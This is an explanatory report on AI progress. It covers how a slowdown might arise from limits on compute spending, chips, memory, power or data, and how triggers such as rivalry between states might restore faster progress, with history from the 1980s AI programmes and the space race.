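# Events that could return AI development to a faster trajectory after a slowdown

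## What counts as a slowdown, and what as a return to a faster pace?

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve. AI has advanced quickly since the early 2020s, but its pace depends on inputs that can run short, such as money, computer chips and research ideas, and on decisions that companies and governments can reverse. A trigger is an event that raises the rate of improvement after a slowdown. The main candidates are rivalry between states and between companies, expensive AI systems that produce scientific results, a new cycle of investment, and better methods of building AI.

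Much of this subject is hypothetical, because a slowdown may not happen. Data running into August 2026 showed no slowdown at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date and the companies that build them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the top score on its main index had risen linearly since September 2024. Some leading developers have nevertheless begun to delay work on purpose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

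### What goes into AI progress

Today's leading systems are built on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights through training. They first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which according to Bengio and colleagues takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a mathematical problem correctly. Running the finished model is called inference, and every answer requires some calculation. Since late 2024 developers have also sold "reasoning" models, which solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and so need more calculation during inference.

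Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training AI systems, running them or doing experiments. Its supply depends on how much developers spend and on price-performance, which is how much compute a dollar buys. The largest part of that spending is capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the ten largest training runs at any given time grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, puts the compute and infrastructure spending of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic. Spending growth is the obvious place to look for a future slowdown, because no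 budget can quadruple every year for long.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Its gains multiply with those from added compute. If a developer uses four times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need half as much for the same result, the effect is the same as using eight times as much compute with last year's methods. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a chip shortage can slow algorithmic progress too.

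Data is the remaining input. Developers collect it from the internet, pay people to write or label it, and increasingly generate it with other models. One way to generate it is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite a case at the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the student's pre-training. Distillation lets followers copy part of a leader's progress cheaply, but it does little to advance the frontier because a stronger model must already exist to serve as the teacher.

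### Two yardsticks

Developers usually report capability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Single benchmarks make poor long-run measures because, as Epoch AI notes, leading models tend to exhaust them within one to three years. Once every good model scores near 100%, the benchmark can't show further improvement. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by placing many benchmarks and models on a common scale, even where the models had not taken the same tests.

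That work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the link between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, and gives each model a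 best estimate and a range of plausible values. The procedure makes no assumption about release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time is a finding from the scores.

The absolute scores are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. But a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and a steeper rise in scores over time means faster progress.

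The other main yardstick is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Horizons have grown exponentially, so Epoch AI takes their logarithm to get a roughly straight line. When the index was launched, a gain of five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

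METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) put the time horizon of recent models at about a working week and its doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Those figures come second-hand from a report in The Information, so they deserve some caution.

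Both yardsticks rely on tasks that can be marked as passed or failed, and neither measures how useful a system is at an ordinary job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that relying on such tasks favours clear-cut problems and leaves out the mess of real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task completed at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index could therefore keep climbing while practical usefulness stalls, or the reverse. It is still the best single series available for judging whether the frontier has sped up or slowed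 down, because it covers many kinds of task and several years.

### The level and the rate

A slowdown is a drop in the rate of progress, such as the number of points the frontier gains per year. The level, a system's score at a given date, usually keeps rising during a slowdown. New models still set records, but by smaller margins or at longer intervals.

A pause between record scores does not by itself count as a slowdown. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. By December 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7, which puts the frontier's average gain over the whole 21 months at about 9 points a year. That is close to the roughly 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period before April 2024. The flat year, which would have looked like a halt in progress on its own, was a gap between releases,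 although the early scores are uncertain by several points in either direction.

The index also covers only the models that outsiders can test. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a METR investigation at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that the speed-up is clear only when one counts unreleased internal models. Public releases could therefore slow while progress inside the companies remains rapid.

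### Imposed and chosen slowdowns

An imposed slowdown results from limits on money, chips, electric power, data or ideas. A chosen slowdown is one that developers or governments cause on purpose. A legal cap on training runs counts as chosen, even though it would constrain the companies under it, because a government could decide to lift it.

Anthropic provides a recent example of deliberate restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, that is, how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*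 (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right for one company's competitive position, but the effect on the frontier as a whole is small. At 15 index points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, while the 90% range around the score of one recent model, Claude Fable 5, is more than six points wide. One such delay is a chosen postponement, and a chosen slowdown would require many of them across several companies.

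An imposed slowdown can't end until someone finds more money, more chips or a better method, while a chosen one can end if the people who chose it change their minds. By then, chips may be cheaper and researchers may have improved their methods.

### A worked example and three outcomes

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year, about the rate since 2024, until something cuts the gain to 5 points a year for two years. The frontier rises 10 points in those two years instead of 30, so it ends 20 points short. At roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon, that shortfall is four doublings, or a factor of 16. Systems that would have handled 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, would instead handle 10-hour tasks.

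If the rate returns to 15 points a year, the frontier stays 20 points behind where it would have been and reaches every later level of capability 16 months late, the time it takes to gain 20 points at that rate. To close the gap, the frontier has to grow faster than 15 points a year for a while. The time needed is the gap divided by the excess over 15, so the gap closes in two years at 25 points a year and in four years at 20.

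A return to a faster pace can take three forms. In a resumption, progress returns to its old rate, but the delay is permanent. In a temporary catch-up, progress exceeds the old rate for a time, closing some or all of the gap. With a lasting higher rate, progress stays above the old rate after the gap has closed, so the frontier eventually passes the point it would have reached without the slowdown. The table shows points gained since the slowdown began.

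| Years since the slowdown began | No slowdown (15 a year) | Resumption (5, then 15) | Temporary catch-up (5, then 25 for two years, then 15) | Lasting higher rate (5, then 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 130 |

A weaker recovery is also possible. If the rate rose from 5 to 10 points a year, progress would be faster than during the slowdown, but the frontier would fall another 5 points behind its old path every year.

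In the early years, a temporary catch-up can look identical to a lasting higher rate of progress. At the end of 2024, o1's score had brought the frontier back to about its old trend line after the flat year, as a temporary catch-up would have done. The frontier then kept gaining about 13 points a year over the next 18 months, which showed that the higher rate was lasting. Epoch AI now dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024, and notes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

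### Four tests for a trigger

An event is more likely to restore a faster pace if it removes the cause of the slowdown. More money helps if developers have run out of funds, but much less if chip factories are already working at capacity. A method that halves the compute needed for training would ease a shortage of chips but would not lift a legal ban.

A trigger's effect can be measured in points per year on the index. In the worked example, the frontier advances 5 points a year during the slowdown, so a trigger must add 10 to restore the old rate of 15. The acceleration of 2024, the clearest in the index's history, added about 7. An event of that size would raise the example's rate to about 12, which is too slow to count as resumption.

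The effect also has to last. Some events raise the level once and leave the later rate unchanged. A compute overhang, meaning available compute that nobody has yet used for the largest possible training run, would do this because a developer can use up the surplus only once. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises a similar doubt about one strong result on long computer tasks, which might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer could not repeat. A trigger that makes further improvements easier, for example by making researchers permanently more productive, is more likely to produce a lasting increase in the rate.

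One test of a possible trigger is whether anything like it has happened before. The rise of reasoning models is good evidence that a new method can speed up progress. It is weaker evidence that a new method can end a slowdown, because money and compute were growing rapidly throughout and progress at the frontier had not slowed for long. Examples of actual recoveries have to come from earlier decades of AI research or from other technologies, where the causes and the sums of money were different. A trigger without a precedent is still possible, but the case for it then depends entirely on the explanation of how it would work.

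## What could slow AI development, and how long would it last?

Since 2022, AI companies have increased their compute mostly by spending more, and only partly through cheaper chips, so an imposed slowdown would most likely begin with spending. Large projects also take longer than small ones, and memory chips, electricity and training text could all run short at around the same time. More money would fix some of these problems but do little about others.

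### When spending stops rising

The basic calculation comes from *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), which compares the systems that companies used, or planned to use, for their largest training runs. The last row is Nesov's projection.

| Year | Chips | Speed (operations per second) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s (for GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
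| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of training systems rises roughly 160-fold, or about 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and larger budgets account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, costs rose 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

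Six years of growth at 3.55-fold a year multiply training compute by about 2,000. If spending then stays flat, only price-performance goes on improving, and the number of years n that it takes to gain another factor of 2,000 follows from

1.4^n = 2,000, so n = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6

The second increase would therefore end around 2050. Compute for the largest runs, which had doubled about every seven months, would double every 25 months.

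One of several objections in the replies to the post concerns the profit margins of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. If competition removed most of that margin, data centres with Nvidia chips might cost 30–60% less. Nesov answers that this saving can happen only once, and that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If the cut came before 2029, it would add to the fast period and sharpen the contrast with the slower period after it.

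Another reply estimates the growth of compute in one training run from the computing power per square millimetre of chip, the total chip area produced, and the share of that area used in the run. The commenter expected these to grow by factors of about 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year over the next three years, or 3.3 combined, which is close to Nesov's figure. After the boom the share would stop growing, but chip production might still grow 1.3-fold a year and computing power per square millimetre 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold combined. Nesov accepted a similar estimate based on investment. If investment grows 1.1-fold a year, compute grows about 1.55-fold a year once improvements in price-performance are included, and the second 2,000-fold increase ends around 2045.

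A third objection, by contrast, is that even 2050 could be too early. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, so flat spending on chips could also slow the gains in price-performance.

The disputed factors move the end date by about five years, so the conclusion that growth would be slow still holds. The start date is much less certain because it depends on AI failing to become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Nesov doesn't particularly expect the whole scenario to come true. Spending limits depend on revenue and financing conditions, which can change far more quickly than the price of computation.

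### Bigger projects take longer

Investors who want to keep spending still have to wait for construction. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's investment in compute adds about a year to the wait. By its estimates, a company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, the company needs a very large data centre or a new power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, chip makers would have to build new cutting-edge factories, which takes four to five years.

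Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once. They fund a tenfold step, see what customers will spend on the resulting product, and then decide whether to fund the next one. The longer each step takes, the later that evidence arrives. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. When Epoch AI included lead times, it got a date of about 2035 instead.

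The effect may be smaller than Epoch AI estimates, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it could be half as large. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes up to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Spending has also exceeded the baseline so far, with OpenAI's compute spending growing about threefold a year according to the 2026 estimates.

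Developers could also move existing compute from other uses into training. Epoch AI expected this to keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. If that was right, developers run out of compute to move in 2026 or 2027, and training runs can then grow no faster than total compute.

### How much slower would AI improve?

To turn slower compute growth into slower progress, one needs a model of how the two are connected. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built one around METR's time horizon. In their first equation the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms:

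Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A compute slowdown therefore slows AI development both by making training runs smaller and by limiting the experiments that researchers can run.

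Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that the time horizon is a power-law function of compute, so its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. With Nesov's figures, a fall in compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to about 26.

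The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate. Systems that succeed half the time on one-month tasks then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that succeed 80% of the time on these tasks arrive seven years later than they would without the slowdown. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because systems start out handling shorter tasks at that level, so more of the progress toward one-month tasks has to happen while compute growth is slow.

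The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a limited stock of chips. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly. By a rough estimate, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A very large workforce of AI systems doing research could change the result more, but the forecast doesn't cover that case. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep roughly constant shares of compute, that price-performance improves as it did from 2018 to 2025, and that the power law holds for longer tasks than any yet measured.

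A test of the power law used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, and for 95% after a correction for models that had used their training compute inefficiently. The fit is good for 30 data points, but the line flattens somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, increasing from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

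More recent data fit the model less well. OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. According to a second-hand figure that Faisal reported, time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, almost twice as fast. Compute growth has sped up much less. Spending grows threefold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, so compute grows 4.2-fold a year, which is about a fifth faster than before on the logarithmic scale that the model uses. This comparison is crude, because the spending includes compute that serves customers, but it suggests that something other than compute has sped up progress, perhaps reasoning training or the use of AI in research. If so, a compute slowdown might delay progress by less than seven years.

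### Chips, memory and power

Some shortages persist no matter how much buyers offer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all probably continue to 2030. But the largest training runs can't keep growing at their current rate for long after that. In its figures, they grow four- to fivefold a year, while the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold. This is possible for now because a single run uses only about 2.5% of the total, but at those rates its share nearly doubles every year and passes a third after four years. By about 2030, training runs would have to slow to the pace of chip production, even with unlimited funds. One reply to Nesov expected factory capacity to become a problem as early as 2028.

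Memory chips are already in short supply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes the shortage to demand for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them. SK Hynix, a large South Korean manufacturer, predicted in July that the shortage would peak in 2027 (TechSpot, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*). In October it forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030, because the most advanced production processes are difficult and plants take time to build (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*). The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports that the company's new $13 billion complex won't open until 2030, and that its rival Samsung expects the shortage to last at least until 2028 (*SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*).

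SK Hynix, which forecast that the memory shortage will last until 2030, profits from scarcity. It had just reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), and TechRadar points out that memory makers need to talk up their future sales. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worry that record spending on data centres could end in oversupply, and Howell raises the same risk.

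Signed customer contracts are the best evidence for a long memory shortage. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports long-term contracts for more than half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. Those contracts provide little evidence about 2029 or 2030, so the shortage could plausibly ease anytime between 2028 and 2030. It would ease sooner if AI spending fell, and any developer that then wanted to expand could buy memory cheaply.

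Electric power will begin to hold back training runs around 2030, according to an estimate cited in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A single run might by then draw 6 gigawatts, whereas all the data centres in the United States together have used about 20. Developers can ease the strain on local grids by splitting a run between sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model. Beyond that, they need new power stations, and Epoch AI notes that the largest American ones have taken two to six years to build. A power shortage that caught the industry unprepared could last about that long.

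### Training data

Spending more money hardly increases the supply of human-written text. Nesov estimated how much of it "mixture-of-experts" models would need. These models save compute by using only a small part of the network for each piece of text, but they need more data. A model that uses one thirty-second of its network at a time might need 240 tokens (words or fragments of words) for every weight in use. That comes to about 400 trillion tokens for the largest system of 2026 and 1,400 trillion for the projected system of 2028.

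Common Crawl, an unfiltered copy of the web, contains roughly 240 trillion tokens. Two models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, had disclosed training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. A model can train on the same text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit. That nearly covers the data needed in 2026. For 2028, a developer would need to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov doubts would work well. One commenter thought even this was too generous, because very large collections already contain many explanations of the same facts.

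Epoch AI agrees that human-written text might run out by 2030 but expects that data in general won't. Developers can use images and video, and they can let a model attempt problems with checkable answers and reward it for correct attempts. In 2025, Nesov worried that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do. In an experiment he cites, the original model overtook the reasoning-trained one once both had enough attempts at each problem, somewhere between 8 and 400. Frontier models have kept improving for more than a year since then, which makes a hard ceiling look less likely. The doubt remains for work that a program can't check, and Hobbs and colleagues note that gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pre-training.

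### If higher ability costs too much

Progress could also slow because each further step in ability needs more compute than anyone can afford. AI systems might then reach the level of a fairly clever person, good enough for most office work, and stay there. They might keep becoming more reliable and handling longer tasks, so their time horizon could keep rising even if they got no better at hard, unfamiliar problems. Automating AI research would help only a little, because the automated researchers would need just as much compute for each further gain.

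There is no direct evidence for such a limit. Brilliant people show that something the size of a brain can support very high ability, but not that AI developers can reach that ability cheaply or go far beyond it. If the limit exists, it would last longer than a shortage of chips or power. If an advance needed 1,000 times more compute at the same cost, developers would have to wait about 20 years for price-performance to improve that much, unless someone found a much cheaper method.

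### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues used these uncertainties to define four classes of scenario for 2030. The task lengths in the table are for software engineering at a 50% success rate.

| Scenario | How it comes about | Assumed trend in task length | Mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Current methods hit fundamental limits, or investment collapses | Levels off at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
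| Progress slows | The easy gains run out and investors see lower returns | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Larger training runs or new methods keep paying off | Doubles at the 2025 rate | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI help with research combine | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

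They used information up to October 2025, gave no probabilities and called all four scenarios plausible. The experts they consulted mostly expected an outcome in the range of the middle two. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British government exercise, similarly sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

The parallel with airliners is the bleakest of the four. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made faster passenger aircraft impractical and kept airliners at about 500 knots. If AI stalled for a similarly basic reason, most of the triggers in the following sections would fail to speed it up again.

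A year later, the lower end of the range already looks out of date. Faisal's second-hand figure for recent models is about a working week, which is ten times the "stalls" value for 2030. It is also close to the "slows" value, or above it if the OECD's two days are working days. Progress could still stop now, but at a higher level than the first scenario describes.

### The trend in late 2026

The main measures of capability show no slowdown. Epoch's index was still rising in a straight line in August 2026, and time horizons were growing faster than in 2025. Spending on compute was still rising quickly. The contrary evidence is the internal OpenAI data that Naam cites, but those data cover only four months, and although they show slower growth than METR's series, that growth has not necessarily slowed over time. Apart from the delays that some developers chose, the clearest signs of strain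 are in the supply of memory.

Good results in 2026 are weak evidence about later years, because progress lags behind growth in compute. Developers need time to learn how to use larger systems, and researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the compute they have. Someone replying to Nesov guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. The same delay would probably follow an increase in compute, so a new supply might take a year or more to show up in the index.

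Most of the limits could arrive between 2027 and 2030, so it is risky to consider any of them alone. New funding in 2029 would achieve little if memory and power were still scarce, and a new power station wouldn't help a developer that couldn't pay for chips.

| Cause of the slowdown | Expected duration | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops rising | 17 to 22 years to repeat the compute growth of 2022–2028 | Revenue or financing for larger budgets; faster gains in price-performance |
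| Longer lead times | About one more year for each tenfold increase in scale | Faster construction; early permits; earlier evidence of returns |
| Chip factories at full capacity | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 to build one | New factories; chips that do more per unit of area |
| Memory shortage | Until some time between 2028 and 2030 | New plants, or a fall in demand |
| Power shortage, from about 2030 | Roughly 2 to 6 years | New power stations; training runs split between sites |
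| Human-written text runs out, by about 2030 | Permanent for text, but perhaps with little effect | Generated data, images and video; methods that learn more from less |
| Higher ability needs unaffordable compute | About 20 years for each 1,000-fold increase | A much cheaper method |
| Current methods reach a basic limit | Indefinite | A new method |

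## Does rivalry between states speed up a stalled technology?

If private investors stopped increasing their spending on AI, governments would be the most obvious alternative source of money, and fear of a rival is a common reason for governments to spend a lot quickly. In the expected sequence, a visible success in another country alarms politicians, who then approve funding, speed up permits or relax rules. Researchers hire people and buy computers, and better systems follow some years later.

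The first half of that sequence has happened many times. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing research, lists the Second World War, Korea, Sputnik, Vietnam, the oil shocks and worries about competitiveness as crises that led to new forms of government support. The list leaves out scares that led to no new support, and creating a new agency doesn't guarantee faster progress. The historical cases differ most in what happened after the money arrived.

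### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent comes from AI research. In autumn 1981 Japan unveiled plans for a "fifth generation" of computers, and in 1982 its government announced a national programme to build them. The machines were supposed to combine many parallel processors with AI software that could reason and handle human language. The programme ran for about a decade and cost the government roughly $400 million. It produced working parallel computers, but none displaced ordinary machines in the market.

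Its effect abroad was arguably larger. An American government seminar paper from the period, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) later published, suggested that the Japanese had perhaps "done a great service" by focusing the world's attention on advanced computing. By then Britain, France, West Germany and the European Economic Community all had research projects.

Britain is the best test of whether rivalry can revive a stalled field, because AI research there had stalled. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a damning review that put the real benefits of AI at least 25 years away, and the field suffered for a decade. According to Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, the Japanese plans changed this by prompting the British government to launch the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort by companies and universities that covered software, microchips, human-computer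 interfaces and AI. The AI researchers called their part "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to distance it from Lighthill's verdict.

The money took years to reach researchers. In February 1983, over a year after Japan unveiled its plans, a minister said the government was still considering its response, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament's debates. By July 1985, officials had allocated £133 million of the government's £200 million share to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

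The United States replied with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), a history based on interviews and agency records, traces the idea to Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who proposed a large new programme in autumn 1981 because he thought several technologies were ready for it. The Japanese announcement came at the same time by coincidence and did not prompt his idea. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, came to believe that the Japanese project was no great threat, but he saw that it could help the agency get new money. In his written proposal of September 1982, Kahn gave competition with Japan as the reason to spend $648–730 million over six years.

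President Reagan was also raising defence spending at a record peacetime rate, so Congress might have funded some version of the programme anyway. The fear of Japan made it easier to win support for an existing plan. In a future slowdown, how quickly a government reacts could also depend on whether somebody already has a plan ready.

Companies moved faster than DARPA. Early in 1982, eighteen industry leaders met and formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which opened in September 1983 and invested $300 million over eight years. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of joint research, at very little cost to the government, and by 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered.

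### What the money bought

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years on the programme, which aimed to build computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. The published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), presented the programme as a response to critical problems in defence. According to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020), an earlier draft had treated military uses as a by-product of general research, but Cooper wanted more emphasis on them because Congress had made funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. The programme therefore promised a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and systems for planning battles.

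It made progress on narrow tasks. In January 1986 a speech system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised 250 words, and by 1987 it handled 1,000 with 95% accuracy. A system that tracked the readiness of the Navy's Pacific ships did in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. DARPA also estimated that it had helped 100 students earn doctorates in computer science by autumn 1988.

The programme did not achieve general machine intelligence. A vision system built to steer a vehicle couldn't be used in a factory, and Salisbury writes that adding computer power hadn't solved the problem. The programme had sped up the construction of faster computers without producing the ideas AI needed to use them.

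The funding also fell short from early on, as Roland's figures show.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available or spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

DARPA had about three-quarters of the planned money over these four years. Part of the 1985 shortfall arose because DARPA handed some chip research to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. Then Congress cut defence research, and a law of December 1985 imposed automatic cuts across the federal budget. Reagan exempted missile defence, so other programmes absorbed its share of the cuts. Rivalry with the Soviet Union thus took money from a programme that rivalry with Japan had helped to start.

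In late 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, Jacob Schwartz, decided that AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and that a crash programme couldn't supply them. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and by 1990 the programme had dropped its original AI goals. But Schwartz began to fund some new approaches, including models based on the brain's networks of neurons. Today's AI systems descend from those models, which had largely been passed over during the race with Japan in favour of methods that already looked promising.

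Britain's programme ended in a similar way. Georghiou, one of its official evaluators, says it largely met its technical objectives and strengthened academic research. But few British companies were willing or able to use the results, and the leading participants, such as GEC and Plessey, kept losing ground. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which was reportedly much worse than the alternative.

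Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a committee then asked for $1.5 billion to extend the work. In October 1987, with less than a year of Alvey left, a minister still had no successor programme to announce, according to Hansard's *Alvey Programme*. Georghiou believes that the lack of commercial follow-up contributed to the second "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dried up.

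Rivalry restarted public funding for AI in Britain after a ten-year slump, and the revival lasted about five years. This could happen again, but money would help much less if AI slowed because current methods had reached a limit, as those of the 1980s had. The precedent is less discouraging if AI slowed because investors stopped paying for larger systems that still worked better than small ones, since public money would then address the cause of the slowdown.

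### Sputnik and the race to the Moon

The space race shows what a government can do when alarm leads it to spend heavily. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States created NASA the following year. But President Eisenhower declined an all-out race, and most of the money came only after May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing.

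NASA then grew rapidly, according to *Moonshot*, a working paper by Kantor and Whalley (2023). In 2021 dollars, its budget rose from roughly $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. Its contractors employed 30,500 people in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. The decision to go to the Moon came three and a half years after Sputnik. The budget peaked about five years later, and the landing came three years after that. By 1970, a year after the landing, NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to 1.9%.

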